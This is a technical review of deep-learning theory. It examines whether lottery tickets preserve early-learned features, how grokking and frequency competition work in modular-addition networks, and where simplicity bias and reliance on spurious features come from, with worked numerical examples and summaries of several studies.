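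The masks in these experiments remove individual connections, so they can change features without training any weights. Strong tickets are therefore not evidence that a network can succeed with its random features unchanged. An ordinary ticket's mask also depends on the labels, so even a ticket whose weights are reset to step 0 probably starts with features partly shaped by earlier training.

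## Are winning tickets early versions of learned features?

A ticket's mask may pick out weights that were close to useful features from the start, as well as carrying over what the full network learned. This is plausible because tickets in small networks such as LeNet train well from their initial weights. Researchers have looked for these partly formed features with proofs and in networks small enough to interpret.

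### The first gradient step

Shi, Wei and Liang (2023), in *Provable Guarantees for Neural Networks via Gradient Feature Learning*, argue that a ticket consists of the hidden units whose first gradients point in useful directions. They study a two-layer classifier with labels y of +1 or −1. Unit i computes max(0, wᵢ·x − bᵢ) and has output weight aᵢ. The initial weights are random but come in cancelling groups, so the network starts with an output of zero for every input. The first gradient for wᵢ is then a constant times aᵢ times

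G(wᵢ, bᵢ) = the average over all examples of yx, counting only those on which the unit is active.

Suppose the data form four equally common clusters. The clusters at (3, 0) and (−3, 0) have label +1, and those at (0, 3) and (0, −3) have label −1. A unit with w = (1, 0.2) and b = 1 is active only near (3, 0). Treating each cluster as a single point gives G = (0.75, 0), so a large step lines the unit up with that cluster. A unit with w = (1, 1) and b = 1 is active near both (3, 0) and (0, 3), so its G is (0.75, −0.75), which doesn't line up with any cluster.

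Shi and colleagues call a direction a gradient feature if a randomly initialised unit has at least probability p of getting a sufficiently large G close to it. They compare the trained network with the best small network of r units that all point along gradient features. After one step, a network of 4m hidden units contains on the order of r√(mp) units that can do almost as well as this small network, given the right output weights. Shi and colleagues prove that training only these units, the winning ticket, from that point gives essentially the same error guarantee as training the whole network, within a similar number of steps.

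The proof assumes bounded inputs, fixed biases, a fresh sample at each step and a loss such as the logistic loss. It also requires a very wide network, with m of order r⁴/(pε⁴), where ε is the extra error allowed. Ignoring constants and logarithms, if r = 4, p = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the network has about a billion hidden units and the ticket keeps about 6,400 of them.

In this theory, the ticket is made of learned features, but one training step is enough to learn them. Later steps change the first layer little and mostly fit the output weights. The useful units may not exist at the start, which agrees with the finding that larger networks need rewinding to a point slightly after initialisation. Learning features in that first step can also greatly reduce the number of units and examples needed. For four clusters arranged as above in d dimensions, the theory shows that roughly log d hidden units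 and (log d)² examples are enough to reach a small constant error. Methods with fixed features need on the order of d² of each to do much better than guessing.

However, the theorem doesn't compare the ticket with a random choice of units. In the numerical example, the ticket has about 1,600 units for each of the four features. Because at least 1 per cent of all units receive each useful gradient, 160,000 units chosen at random, still less than 0.02 per cent of the network, would contain about as many. The proof therefore shows that a small subnetwork can succeed, but not that finding the right one matters much. The proof also removes whole units after a training step, whereas Frankle and Carbin removed individual weights and reset the rest to their original values.

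### Reading a ticket's features

In *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, Bebchuk and Shavit study networks whose features they can read directly. The networks learn Boolean rules made of clauses, such as "A, B, C and D are all true, or E, F, G and H are". The inputs pass through an embedding matrix before the hidden layer, so the hidden weights look unstructured even after training. Multiplying the hidden weights by the embedding matrix gives each hidden unit's response to each original input, and these responses show clear patterns.

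A trained unit that counts in favour of "true" tends to have four positive responses to a clause, while a unit that counts against it tends to have one positive response and three negative ones. Bebchuk and Shavit call these patterns codes. They measure how far a unit is from a code before training by the number of its responses that have the wrong sign.

Pruning a hidden weight immediately changes several of these responses, because the weight contributes to each of them. Suppose a unit has weights 1 and 2, and the embedding turns them into responses of 1 + 2 = 3 and 1 − 2 = −1. Removing the second weight leaves responses of 1 and 1, so the signs change from mixed to all positive without any training. In one of their networks, a mask that kept a quarter of the hidden weights gave 85.6 per cent accuracy with the weights at their initial values. Retraining raised this to 96.3 per cent, compared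 with 97.8 per cent for the full network.

To see how much the choice of mask matters, they compared networks with the same number of hidden-layer weights. The last column gives the share of each network's final codes that had at most one wrong sign at the start.

| Network | Hidden-layer weights | Test accuracy (%) | Final codes that started close (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 16 units, unpruned | 256 | 70.7 | 60.9 |
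| 32 units, random mask | 256 | 73.6 | 54.6 |
| 32 units, ticket from initial weights | 256 | 76.7 | 69.3 |
| 32 units, ticket from epoch 10 | 256 | 76.9 | 78.9 |
| 32 units, unpruned | 512 | 77.1 | 59.4 |

Spreading the same number of weights over more units helped even with a random mask, but the ticket almost matched the unpruned network, which had twice as many weights. The share of unit-clause pairs that were close to a code ("near-codes") was about the same under the ticket's mask (37.1 per cent) and the random one (37.0 per cent). However, the ticket's near-codes were more often in the places where codes later formed. After training, the ticket from initial weights had recovered 53 per cent of the unpruned network's codes on the same units, compared with 20 per cent for the random mask.

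This is direct evidence that a ticket can preserve half-formed features. However, full training discarded many near-codes, mostly on units that were already close to several codes that would have interfered with one another. When tickets were retrained, a code often formed on a different unit than in the full network. Bebchuk and Shavit conclude that a ticket preserves a compatible set of features rather than a fixed list of units.

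The mask did worse when Bebchuk and Shavit replaced the initial weights with fresh random ones, as expected if the half-formed features lie in the weights and the mask together. They don't claim that the same codes exist in other architectures. An image network has no known list of codes to measure distance from.

### A lottery inside each hidden unit

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the lottery as a metaphor for a different competition, between frequencies within each hidden unit. In their networks, each unit contains a mixture of all the frequencies at random initialisation (eleven for addition modulo 23). After training, it contains a wave of only one frequency, and the researchers ask which one survives.

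For one frequency in one unit, let α be the strength of the wave in the input weights and β its strength in the output weights. Let D be the mismatch between their phases, which is zero when the output phase is twice the input phase. With small initial weights, squared units and the whole addition table modulo p as training data, gradient flow gives approximately

dα/dt = 2pαβ cos D and dβ/dt = pα² cos D.

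As in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, each frequency grows independently of the others. A frequency with D = 60 degrees starts growing half as fast as one with the same strengths and D = 0. Training also pulls D towards zero, which speeds up growth.

A small lead becomes a large one because a frequency grows faster as it gets stronger. When D = 0 and α = √2β, β grows as β₀/(1 − 2pβ₀t). If two such frequencies start at 1.1 and 1, in some very small unit, the second has reached only 10 when the first reaches 110. The equations stop being accurate once the weights are no longer small, but by then one frequency may dominate.

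He et al. prove that if all the frequencies in a unit start with equal strength, the one with the smallest mismatch comes to dominate with high probability. In their experiments, a larger initial strength also helped a frequency dominate. One can compute both quantities before training starts and use them to forecast which frequency will dominate, but only if one knows that the useful features are waves.

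The winning frequency isn't a lottery ticket in Frankle and Carbin's sense, because it is a wave spread across almost all of a unit's weights, and a mask on individual weights can't isolate it. He et al. also don't prune the network or retrain part of it. One could turn their result into a ticket experiment by keeping only the predicted winner in each unit, at its initial strength, then training the network. If the prediction is right and the losing frequencies contribute nothing useful, this network should match the full one.

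The same competition occurs during grokking. He and colleagues trained a network on three quarters of the table modulo 23 with weight decay. By step 2,200, the network had memorised its training pairs, and one frequency had begun to stand out in each unit, with noise from the other frequencies. Test accuracy was about 70 per cent because the network treats (a, b) and (b, a) alike, so it could answer test pairs whose mirror images were in the training set. It failed on the rest until weight decay had removed much of the noise. As in Nanda and colleagues' transformer, the final features had begun to form well before the network generalised fully.

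### Tickets from networks that have grokked

If tickets preserve features, a ticket taken from a network that has grokked should generalise sooner when retrained. Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023) tested this in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking* on addition modulo 67, training on 40 per cent of the pairs. They pruned a network after it had generalised and retrained the ticket from its initial weights. The ticket's test accuracy rose at almost the same time as its training accuracy. The delay between the two was also shorter in a transformer and on other modular operations, polynomial regression, sparse parity and handwritten digits. Bebchuk and Shavit write that Davies and colleagues also reported in 2024 that tickets shorten the delay.

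How well the tickets generalised depended on when the network was pruned and by how much. Tickets taken before epoch 25,000 didn't fully generalise, and performed about as well as the full network did when the mask was made. The ratio of the time to generalise to the time to memorise was lowest with 70 per cent of the weights removed, and with 90 per cent removed the ticket failed to generalise. Heavier pruning slowed memorising, so the tickets weren't just learning everything faster.

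A ticket starts with a smaller weight norm and fewer weights than the full network, and either difference might explain why it generalises sooner. To control for the norm, Minegishi and colleagues shrank a full network's initial weights until their norm matched the ticket's. They tried this with the Euclidean norm and with the sum of absolute values, and both networks generalised much later than the ticket. To control for sparsity, they pruned networks to the same level before training, either at random or with one of three standard scoring methods (SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow). All the networks pruned by the scoring methods did worse than the unpruned network, and some did worse than the randomly pruned one.

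Minegishi and colleagues conclude that the ticket's structure causes the speed-up. Their controls rule out a small norm or sparsity alone as the cause, but don't show that the structure consists of learned features. A linear model with two fixed features can produce much the same results.

In this example, the earlier two-weight model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, has the same training input (1, 0) and the same settings, but the rule is now y = x₁. The weights start at w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 5. Training soon brings w₁ close to 1, but weight decay takes about 16,000 steps to bring w₂ below w₁. Pruning the smaller weight before then removes w₁, so the ticket can't learn the rule. Pruning later removes w₂, and the ticket generalises as soon as it fits its example. Scaling down the full model's initial weights to match the ticket's initial norm leaves w₂ at about 0.5, which weight decay still has to remove.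 The late ticket works because its mask removes an unhelpful starting weight, and the model's features don't change.

The networks' weights give better evidence for features. The grokked ticket had clear waves in its weights by epoch 2,000, when the full network's weights still looked random. Its mask also followed the pattern of the waves in the trained weights. For example, modulo 5, a wave of frequency 1 has the values 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Removing the two smallest in magnitude keeps the weights for 0, 2 and 3. Doing the same for a wave of frequency 2 keeps the weights for 0, 1 and 4. The mask therefore gives the ticket information about which frequency the trained unit used, even though the surviving weights return to their random starting values.

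This resembles giving a kernel machine the stripes it would otherwise have to learn. Retraining the same mask with fresh random weights would show how much of the speed-up comes from the mask and how much from the initial weights.

Minegishi and colleagues also started from a network that had memorised its training pairs and trained only a mask, leaving the weights unchanged. Test accuracy reached 92 per cent after 2,000 epochs. Ordinary training with weight decay reached 100 per cent by epoch 1,400. Combining the two was faster early on, with 82 per cent at epoch 600 compared with 53 per cent for weight decay alone. The memorising network therefore contained a subnetwork that generalised to most of the test data, but it is unclear whether the useful features were already there or the mask created them.

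The grokked ticket, with 81 per cent of its weights removed, generalised without weight decay. Minegishi and colleagues infer that weight decay helps a network to find a good structure and isn't needed afterwards. The late ticket in the two-weight example doesn't need weight decay either, because pruning has already removed the unneeded weight.

### Compression and falling rank

Small subnetworks might also exist for reasons that have little to do with features. *A Universal Compression Theory* (2025) argues that a very wide network has a much narrower equivalent that learns in the same way, because swapping the hidden units within a layer doesn't change the network's output (permutation symmetry).

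In the simplest case, two hidden units in a two-layer ReLU network start with identical weights, so they receive identical gradients and stay identical. A single unit whose input and output weights are both √2 times theirs produces the same output as the pair, and under gradient flow it keeps doing so throughout training. This holds in both the lazy and rich regimes, so the existence of a small network that trains like a large one isn't evidence of feature learning. But the merged unit has new weights, so this argument doesn't explain why a mask should work best with the original ones.

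*Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights* (Yunis et al., 2024) proposes that falling rank links grokking and lottery tickets. The rank of a weight matrix W is the number of independent input directions the layer responds to. W has the same rank as the neural feature matrix WᵀW, so when the rank falls during training, the directions the layer amplifies also change. If those directions matter to the prediction, this account describes a kind of feature learning rather than an alternative to it.

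Low rank doesn't by itself produce a sparse ticket. A 100-by-100 matrix of ones has rank 1 and no zeros, while the identity matrix of the same size is 99 per cent zeros and has full rank. Explaining tickets by rank also requires showing why removing the smallest weights preserves the few directions that matter.

### Finding the ticket before training

Bebchuk and Shavit tried to choose masks from half-formed features. They ranked pairs of units and clauses by their distance from a code, then kept the weights that contributed most to the closest pairs. Other versions also used movement towards a code during early training. They applied these rules at several points in the first 20 epochs, including before training, and compared them with standard pruning methods.

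The feature-based rules did best in most comparisons. They were only slightly more accurate than keeping the largest weights, but they were clearly better at recovering exact codes. When the ticket started from the original weights, however, a mask taken from the fully trained network did best. The choice of rule also mattered less in wider networks, and with 128 to 256 hidden units every rule reached nearly perfect accuracy. The feature-based rules require knowing the clauses and codes in advance, which amounts to knowing most of the solution.

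Shi and colleagues' theory suggests a method that needs less prior knowledge, because anyone with labelled data can compute the first gradients. However, they define the ticket in terms of the best small network, which isn't known beforehand. A practical version could keep the units whose first gradients are large and point in the same direction as those of many other units, then compare them with a random set of the same size.

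In the closest existing test, Minegishi and colleagues found that SNIP, which scores each weight before training by its size times the size of its gradient, did not speed up grokking. This result is discouraging, but SNIP scores weights one at a time and ignores the direction of a unit's whole gradient, which is what matters according to the theory.

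## Does the preference for simple functions need feature learning?

Networks with random weights and kernel machines with fixed features also show a simplicity bias, so feature learning can't be its only source. But feature learning makes the preference depend on the labels and can make it so strong that a network uses only one cue.

### Four meanings of "simple"

Some researchers call a function simple if it has low frequency, meaning that its output changes slowly as the input changes. Others mean that it has a short description, that it depends on only a few directions in the input, or that it is close to linear. These properties often go together, but a function can have some without the others, as these functions of 100 inputs show.

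| Function | Low frequency | Short description | Few input directions | Near-linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sin(50x₁) | yes | yes | yes | no |
| x₁² + x₂² + … + x₁₀₀² | yes | yes | no | no |
| w₁x₁ + … + w₁₀₀x₁₀₀, with arbitrary weights | yes | no | yes | yes |

The table assumes that each input lies between −0.06 and 0.06, a range over which sin(50x₁) completes about one wave. If the inputs ranged from −1 to 1, it would complete about 16 waves and count as a high-frequency function, although its formula would be just as short. The third function depends on a single direction, given by its weights, but writing it down takes 100 numbers.

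The notions of simplicity in use are therefore not equivalent, as *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) points out. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, lists several others, including the minimum number of parameters a model needs to learn the function, but expects them to agree closely except in carefully constructed examples.

### Random weights already favour simple functions

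Even a single untrained unit with random weights shows a bias. Suppose the unit outputs "true" when b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive, each input is +1 or −1, and b, w₁ and w₂ come from the same normal distribution centred on zero. There are 16 true-or-false functions of two such inputs, so without a bias each would have a probability of 6.25 per cent.

The actual probabilities are uneven. The six functions that ignore at least one input (always true, always false, and each input and its opposite) each have a probability of 10.8 per cent. Eight functions that use both inputs, such as "x₁ and x₂", each have a probability of 4.4 per cent. The remaining two, which test whether the inputs are equal or different, never occur because a single unit can't compute them.

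This bias affects predictions. If the training data label three of the four input pairs, and those labels match x₁, the unit can fit them with either x₁ itself or a function that uses both inputs. Among random weights that fit the three labels, 71 per cent also match x₁, the simpler function, on the fourth pair.

According to Paren's summary, Valle-Pérez and colleagues proposed in 2019 that large networks generalise well because the map from parameters to functions favours simple functions. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that Valle-Pérez's group measured simplicity partly by Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is low when a list of outputs contains repeated patterns. Mingard and colleagues argued in 2025 that networks have a built-in Occam's razor, a strong bias towards functions with short descriptions.

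The strength of the bias depends on the architecture. Paren reports that Teney and colleagues traced the bias to components such as nonlinear units, residual connections and normalisation layers. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), they designed units that favour complex functions. Changing the architecture can therefore weaken or reverse the preference, so feature learning doesn't guarantee simplicity.

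However, counting how often random weights produce each function doesn't show which one gradient descent will reach. Training follows a path from one starting point and may tend towards functions that random weights seldom produce.

### Fixed kernels learn some patterns first

Training a kernel machine adds a preference for patterns with large eigenvalues, because it learns them faster. Under gradient flow with a fixed kernel, the error in a pattern with eigenvalue Λ shrinks in proportion to e^(−Λt). If two patterns have eigenvalues of 1 and 0.01, then at time 5 about 0.7 per cent of the error in the first remains, compared with about 95 per cent in the second.

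For many kernels, the patterns with large eigenvalues are the smooth ones. For example, suppose six points are evenly spaced around a circle. The similarity is 1 between a point and itself, 0.5 between neighbours, 0.1 between points two steps apart and 0 between opposite points. A wave that goes round the circle once has an eigenvalue of 1 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 1.4. A wave that alternates between +1 and −1 has an eigenvalue of 1 − 1 + 0.2 = 0.2, because each point's neighbours have the opposite value and cancel it. The kernel machine therefore corrects errors in the smoother wave seven times as fast.

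Researchers have observed that both neural networks and kernel machines tend to learn low frequencies first, which they call spectral bias. In Kumar and colleagues' polynomial task, the same mechanism favoured linear functions over quadratic ones.

A simplicity bias can last beyond the early part of training without any feature learning. Suppose the patterns with eigenvalues 1 and 0.01 take the same values on every training example but differ elsewhere. A kernel machine trained from zero changes each pattern's contribution in proportion to its eigenvalue, so the first supplies 99 per cent of the final fit. More training doesn't change this, because the error on the training examples is already zero.

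### Feature learning changes the order

In a kernel machine, the inputs and the kernel determine how fast each pattern can be learned, regardless of the labels. Feature learning changes this, as a two-layer linear network shows. Dominé and colleagues solve this network for whitened inputs, which are uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction. On such inputs, a fixed kernel of the kind they study learns every pattern at the same rate.

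Let s be the strength of one pattern linking inputs to labels, and let u = ab be its current strength in the network, where a and b are the corresponding first-layer and second-layer weights. If the initial weights line up with the patterns, each pattern evolves separately. Under the squared loss,

da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab), so du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u).

The factor a² + b² is the NTK for this pattern. If a and b start equal, they stay equal, and the equation becomes

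du/dt = 2u(s − u).

The network now learns a pattern faster as the pattern's learned strength, u, grows. Starting from u = 0.001, it has learned half of a pattern of strength 2 at time 1.90 and half of a pattern of strength 1 at time 3.45. At time 2.5, it has learned 92 per cent of the stronger pattern and 13 per cent of the weaker one.

If one layer starts with much larger weights than the other, a² + b² barely changes. All patterns then approach their final strengths at the same rate, and each reaches half strength at time 0.69/(a² + b²). The moving kernel causes the difference between the two cases.

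This separation can keep the network from learning noise. A chance correlation of strength 0.1, starting from the same u, takes until time 23 to reach half strength. If training stops at time 10, the rich network has learned nearly all of the two stronger patterns and only 7 per cent of the chance correlation. The lazy network has learned the same fraction of each of the three whenever training stops.

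If training continues, though, both networks reach the same function, because in this example the data determine every pattern. Feature learning changes only the order in which the patterns are learned. It can have a lasting effect only if several solutions fit the data, as in the experiments of Notsawo and colleagues, where deep linear networks recovered low-rank rules without an explicit penalty.

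### Learning in steps

Smaller initial weights make the steps more distinct. When u starts at 0.001, the weaker pattern reaches 10 per cent of its final strength just before the stronger one reaches 90 per cent. When u starts at 0.000001, the stronger pattern reaches half strength at time 3.63 and the weaker one at 6.91. Each pattern still takes as long as before to rise from 10 to 90 per cent, so the loss now levels off between the two rises.

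During such a plateau, the network is close to a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some direction. In the example, the network has learned neither pattern at one saddle and only the stronger one at the next. Researchers call this progression saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

The shape of the training loss can help distinguish feature learning from learning with fixed features. When a model that is linear in its weights is trained by gradient flow on a convex loss, such as the squared loss, the rate at which the training loss falls never increases. A plateau followed by a steep drop therefore requires the features to change. This test doesn't work for accuracy, which can jump even when the model's outputs change smoothly.

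*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extends this account to fully connected, convolutional and attention-based networks. In their theory, a function is simple if the network can express it with few hidden units, convolutional kernels or attention heads. For linear networks, this means training finds solutions of increasing rank.

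Deep ReLU networks are harder to analyse. In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) study how training from small initial weights escapes the saddle where all weights are zero. Along the best escape direction, the largest singular value of layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times any other. At layer 16 this ratio is at least 2, so deeper layers are biased towards a single direction. They suggest that the network then visits further saddles, but their theorem covers only the first escape.

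Different parts of an attention network can start learning at different stages. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) analyses a simplified attention model with initial weights of size ε. The first stage lasts about log(1/ε), and during it two weight matrices outside the attention block settle into a rank-one structure. The attention weights stay small during this stage because the leading term that would make them grow is zero at the origin.

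The steps also depend on how the target function is built. *SGD Learning on Neural Networks* (2023) measures this by the target's "leap", roughly the largest number of new input coordinates that the network must learn at once. The function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 1 because each term adds one coordinate to those already learned, while the product x₁x₂x₃ alone has a leap of 3. The paper conjectures that training time grows roughly as d² for the first function and d³ for the second, where d is the number of inputs, which is a factor of 100 when d = 100. Both functions depend on the same three coordinates, so the number of coordinates alone can't explain the difference.

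According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), the proofs are limited to settings such as linear networks and two-layer networks with particular data. Tracking the dynamics throughout training, especially in deeper networks, remains an open problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that the connection to realistic transformers is not fully established, and that many attention heads, each changing gradually, can produce a sharp change in performance.

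### When one simple feature is enough

Shah and colleagues showed in 2020 that the preference can be extreme. In one test, either of two input coordinates could separate the classes perfectly. One threshold was enough for the first coordinate, but the second needed two because one class lay in a middle slab with the other class on both sides. The networks relied on the first coordinate, and *Wormhole Dynamics* reports that they did so even when it had the smaller margin, meaning that its examples lay closer to the boundary.

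Networks trained on their joined digit-and-photograph images showed the same preference. According to Paren, they also found that simplicity bias can hurt generalisation even when the simpler feature predicts the label less well, and that common remedies such as ensembles and adversarial training do not reliably correct it.

Networks sometimes use the complex feature as well as the simple one. In *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, Du (2023) paired each digit with two classes of photograph and used the photograph's class as the label. The digit 1, for example, appeared only with cars and cats. When tested on every combination of digit and photograph class, the network classified 99.73 per cent of images containing a 1 as a car or a cat. When a 1 appeared with a dog, it answered "cat" 99 per cent of the time. The network used the digit to narrow the choice to two classes and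 the photograph to choose between them, even though the photograph alone determined the label.

When the digit determined the label instead, the network made almost no use of the photograph. But the digits were simple only in comparison with the photographs. When Du paired them with plain black-and-white patches, the patches were the simpler cue.

None of these results establishes that feature learning is responsible, because the experiments didn't compare rich networks with lazy ones.

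### Rich and lazy networks compared

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, made that comparison, measuring simplicity by the number of input directions a network depends on. By their definition, a network shows the bias if its output depends almost entirely on a few directions even though the remaining directions would be enough to train another accurate model. The second condition excludes networks that ignore only useless inputs.

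They prove a strong result for the rich regime. Their data have one coordinate, x₁, that separates the classes with a threshold. Any number of other coordinates may also separate them, but only with a nonlinear boundary, and the coordinates are independent once the label is known. An infinitely wide ReLU network with one hidden layer, if its training converges and meets some technical conditions, ends up computing a multiple of

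max(0, γx₁ + 1) − max(0, −γx₁ + 1),

where γ is the margin of x₁ and is at least 1. Every other coordinate has disappeared, even if using them would have made the classifier more robust. Such a network maximises its lowest score for the correct class under a limit on its total weight, and it does this best by putting all the weight on units that read x₁.

Their lazy result covers one family of datasets, in which x₁ is γ for one class and −γ for the other, while every other coordinate is ±1 for the first class and 0 for the second. If there are enough coordinates and γ lies in a suitable range starting at 7, the label predicted by the corresponding NTK classifier depends only on x₁. The theorem doesn't show that the exact output depends only on x₁, so it is weaker as well as narrower than the rich result. But it proves that a network can have an extreme simplicity bias without learning features.

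Morwani and colleagues then trained small networks with 100 hidden units on image features from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. After training, they looked for a few directions in feature space that determined the predictions. To test them, they combined the part of one image's features along those directions with the rest of another image's features. If these directions control the network's predictions, its answer should match the first image's label.

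| Dataset | Regime | Directions | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Match with first image (%) | Match with second image (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Imagenette, two classes | rich | 1 | 93.1 | 89.9 | 49.5 |
| Imagenette, two classes | lazy | 1 | 92.8 | 90.1 | 52.1 |
| Imagenette, ten classes | rich | 10 | 79.5 | 75.9 | 9.3 |
| Imagenette, ten classes | lazy | 15 | 80.0 | 68.3 | 11.9 |
| Waterbirds | rich | 3 | 91.9 | 91.5 | 62.5 |
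| Waterbirds | lazy | 6 | 90.5 | 89.7 | 62.4 |
| Digits joined to photographs | rich | 1 | 99.7 | 94.2 | 55.2 |
| Digits joined to photographs | lazy | 2 | 99.7 | 99.5 | 49.8 |

Both kinds of network depended on very few of the 2,048 available directions. They differed mainly in their weights. The first layer of the rich networks came to respond mainly to a few directions, while that of the lazy networks continued to respond to many. A network can therefore compute a simple function without having simple weights. The first-layer NFM could fail to show that a lazy network's function is simple, though it would show this for a rich network.

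The lazy networks needed more directions on three of the four datasets, but this doesn't show that their bias was weaker. Morwani and colleagues took the rich networks' directions straight from the weights. For the lazy networks, they searched for directions that gave correct predictions and left the other directions uninformative. The two methods might give different numbers even for the same network. The lazy networks also started from image features that an earlier network had learned, so the experiment shows only that the bias needed no further feature learning.

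The bias was consistent between training runs. Morwani and colleagues trained two rich networks independently on the two-class data, and the networks shared about 96 per cent of the errors made by the more accurate one. When the second network was trained without the directions used by the first, the shared proportion fell to 79 per cent. The remaining directions therefore held information that ordinary training repeatedly left unused.

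### Data that no straight boundary can separate

If a threshold on one coordinate can't solve the task, a rich network may still use few features. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, prove this for the early and middle stages of training from small initial weights. While the weights are small, the hidden units barely affect one another. A unit pointing in direction v grows at a rate given by the size of

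G(v) = (1/2n) Σᵢ yᵢ max(0, v·xᵢ),

apart from a slight smoothing of the ReLU that the proof needs.

The four clusters used to illustrate Shi and colleagues' theory can be placed at distance 1 from the origin, with label +1 at (±1, 0) and −1 at (0, ±1). A hidden unit that points at a cluster then has a growth rate of 0.125, while one halfway between two neighbouring clusters has a growth rate of zero, because their contributions cancel. Units also turn as they grow, and those that line up with a cluster soon dominate. Adding hidden units makes the network more likely to find all four cluster directions, but doesn't add new directions for it to find.

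In a test with 4,096 hidden units, nearly all ended up pointing in one of the four predicted directions, and the few exceptions had smaller weights. The prediction also held when the clusters were not at right angles. The proof for the end of training relies on an assumption about how a four-unit network converges, and Tsoy and Konstantinov support this assumption with simulations.

This kind of simplicity requires feature learning, since lazy units would stay close to their random starting directions. It isn't harmful here, because four directions are enough to classify all four clusters.

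### Complex functions and strong feature learning

A network can also change its features a lot to fit a complicated function. *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* (Göring, London and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the strength of feature learning, or how much the representation changes, from its quality. It measures quality as the test error of kernel regression with the NTK minus the network's test error.

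On staircase functions such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, the network's advantage became very large after about 1,000 examples. But like Nam and colleagues' measure, the amount of kernel change didn't distinguish true labels from shuffled ones on CIFAR-10. It did distinguish them on the staircase functions, but this difference vanished when Göring and colleagues multiplied the network's output by 100, with no corresponding change in test error.

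Shuffled labels follow no simple rule, so a network that fits them has to learn a complicated function. Strong feature learning can therefore still produce a complex function. A preference for simplicity only affects which of the functions that fit the data the network learns.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) predicts how that choice should change with more data. It treats learning as compression, which means minimising the total number of bits needed to describe a rule and correct its errors. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and is right 90 per cent of the time, while a perfect rule takes 1,000 bits. Correcting the shortcut takes about 0.47 bits per example, so the perfect rule needs fewer bits in total after about 1,900 examples. If the shortcut made no errors in training, no amount of data would favour the longer rule.

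Marty and colleagues report that networks followed the predicted sequence of solutions on a partly synthetic benchmark. The theory predicts when a network will switch features, but not whether it does so by learning new features or by reweighting existing ones.

### When the preference helps and when it hurts

Paren's experiments on parity show both effects. The label depends on whether a hidden half of the input bits contains an odd number of ones. This rule has a short description but is far from smooth, because changing any one of those bits changes the answer. An ordinary fully connected network and a small transformer both learned a 16-bit version perfectly from 8,000 examples, about one eighth of all possible inputs, although they could have memorised the examples instead. A preference for functions with short descriptions might explain this success, but a preference for smooth ones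 wouldn't.

In another test, Paren combined one parity feature that always gave the right label with five shorter ones that were right 60 per cent of the time. Both models fitted nearly all of the 8,000 training examples, but they mostly failed to use the perfect feature when it had 10 or more bits. Paren attributes this to a lack of data, but each of the 1,024 possible values of a 10-bit feature would appear about eight times in the training set, and the models had learned a longer parity when it was the only feature. The models may have relied on the weaker features instead, although the extra inputs also made memorising easier.

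Paren also concludes that transformers have a stronger simplicity bias than fully connected networks, because they did better with noisy labels but worse on long parities. However, some of the transformers' failures are evidence of slow training rather than a preference for simpler functions. On an 18-bit parity with 80,000 examples, the transformer scored 50.1 per cent on the test after 10,000 steps, but it had not yet learned the training data either, where it scored 50.6 per cent. With 100,000 steps, it reached 100 per cent on both.

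## Does feature learning make networks rely on spurious features?

A preference for simple functions does harm when the simplest useful function depends on a spurious feature. Researchers often test for this with Waterbirds, a set of images made by pasting waterbirds and landbirds onto new backgrounds. The background matches the bird in 95 per cent of the training images, according to *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026).

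Two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. Waterbirds on water and landbirds on land are the majority groups, and the mismatched pairs are the minority groups. A model's worst-group accuracy is its lowest accuracy on any of the four groups. A model that used only the background would score 95 per cent on images with the same mix of groups as the training set, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero.

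A model can have low worst-group accuracy without relying on a spurious feature. Bell and Sagun (2023), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, built a two-way classification task from an easy pair of classes (flowers and aquatic mammals) and a hard pair (medium-sized mammals and carnivores). The groups were equal in size and the task contained no misleading cue. A ResNet-18 fitted both groups perfectly but did worse on new images from the hard pair, and the gap was larger than when they trained a separate network on each pair. A low score on landbirds over water could mean that those birds are hard to recognise. Changing the background behind the same bird would distinguish between the two explanations.

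### A misleading cue in a linear model

A model with fixed features can also rely on a spurious feature. Suppose the label y and an attribute a are each +1 or −1, and a equals y in 95 per cent of examples. A linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ receives the core input x₁ = y and the spurious input x₂ = 2a.

Under the squared loss, the first gradient step from zero makes each weight proportional to the average of its input times the label. This average is 1 for the core input x₁ and 2 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 1.8 for the spurious input, so the weights are proportional to (1, 1.8). The margin, which is the output times the label, is proportional to 1 + 3.6 = 4.6 for majority examples and 1 − 3.6 = −2.6 for minority ones. The model therefore gets every minority example wrong, although x₁ alone is enough to classify every example correctly.

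If the spurious input has size s and agrees with the label in a fraction p of examples, the same calculation shows that the model initially misclassifies the minority whenever s²(2p − 1) > 1. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) prove a result of the same form for networks in the lazy regime. They also tracked the outputs of a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds, using images of landbirds on land. The outputs for the background alone settled much sooner than those for the bird alone.

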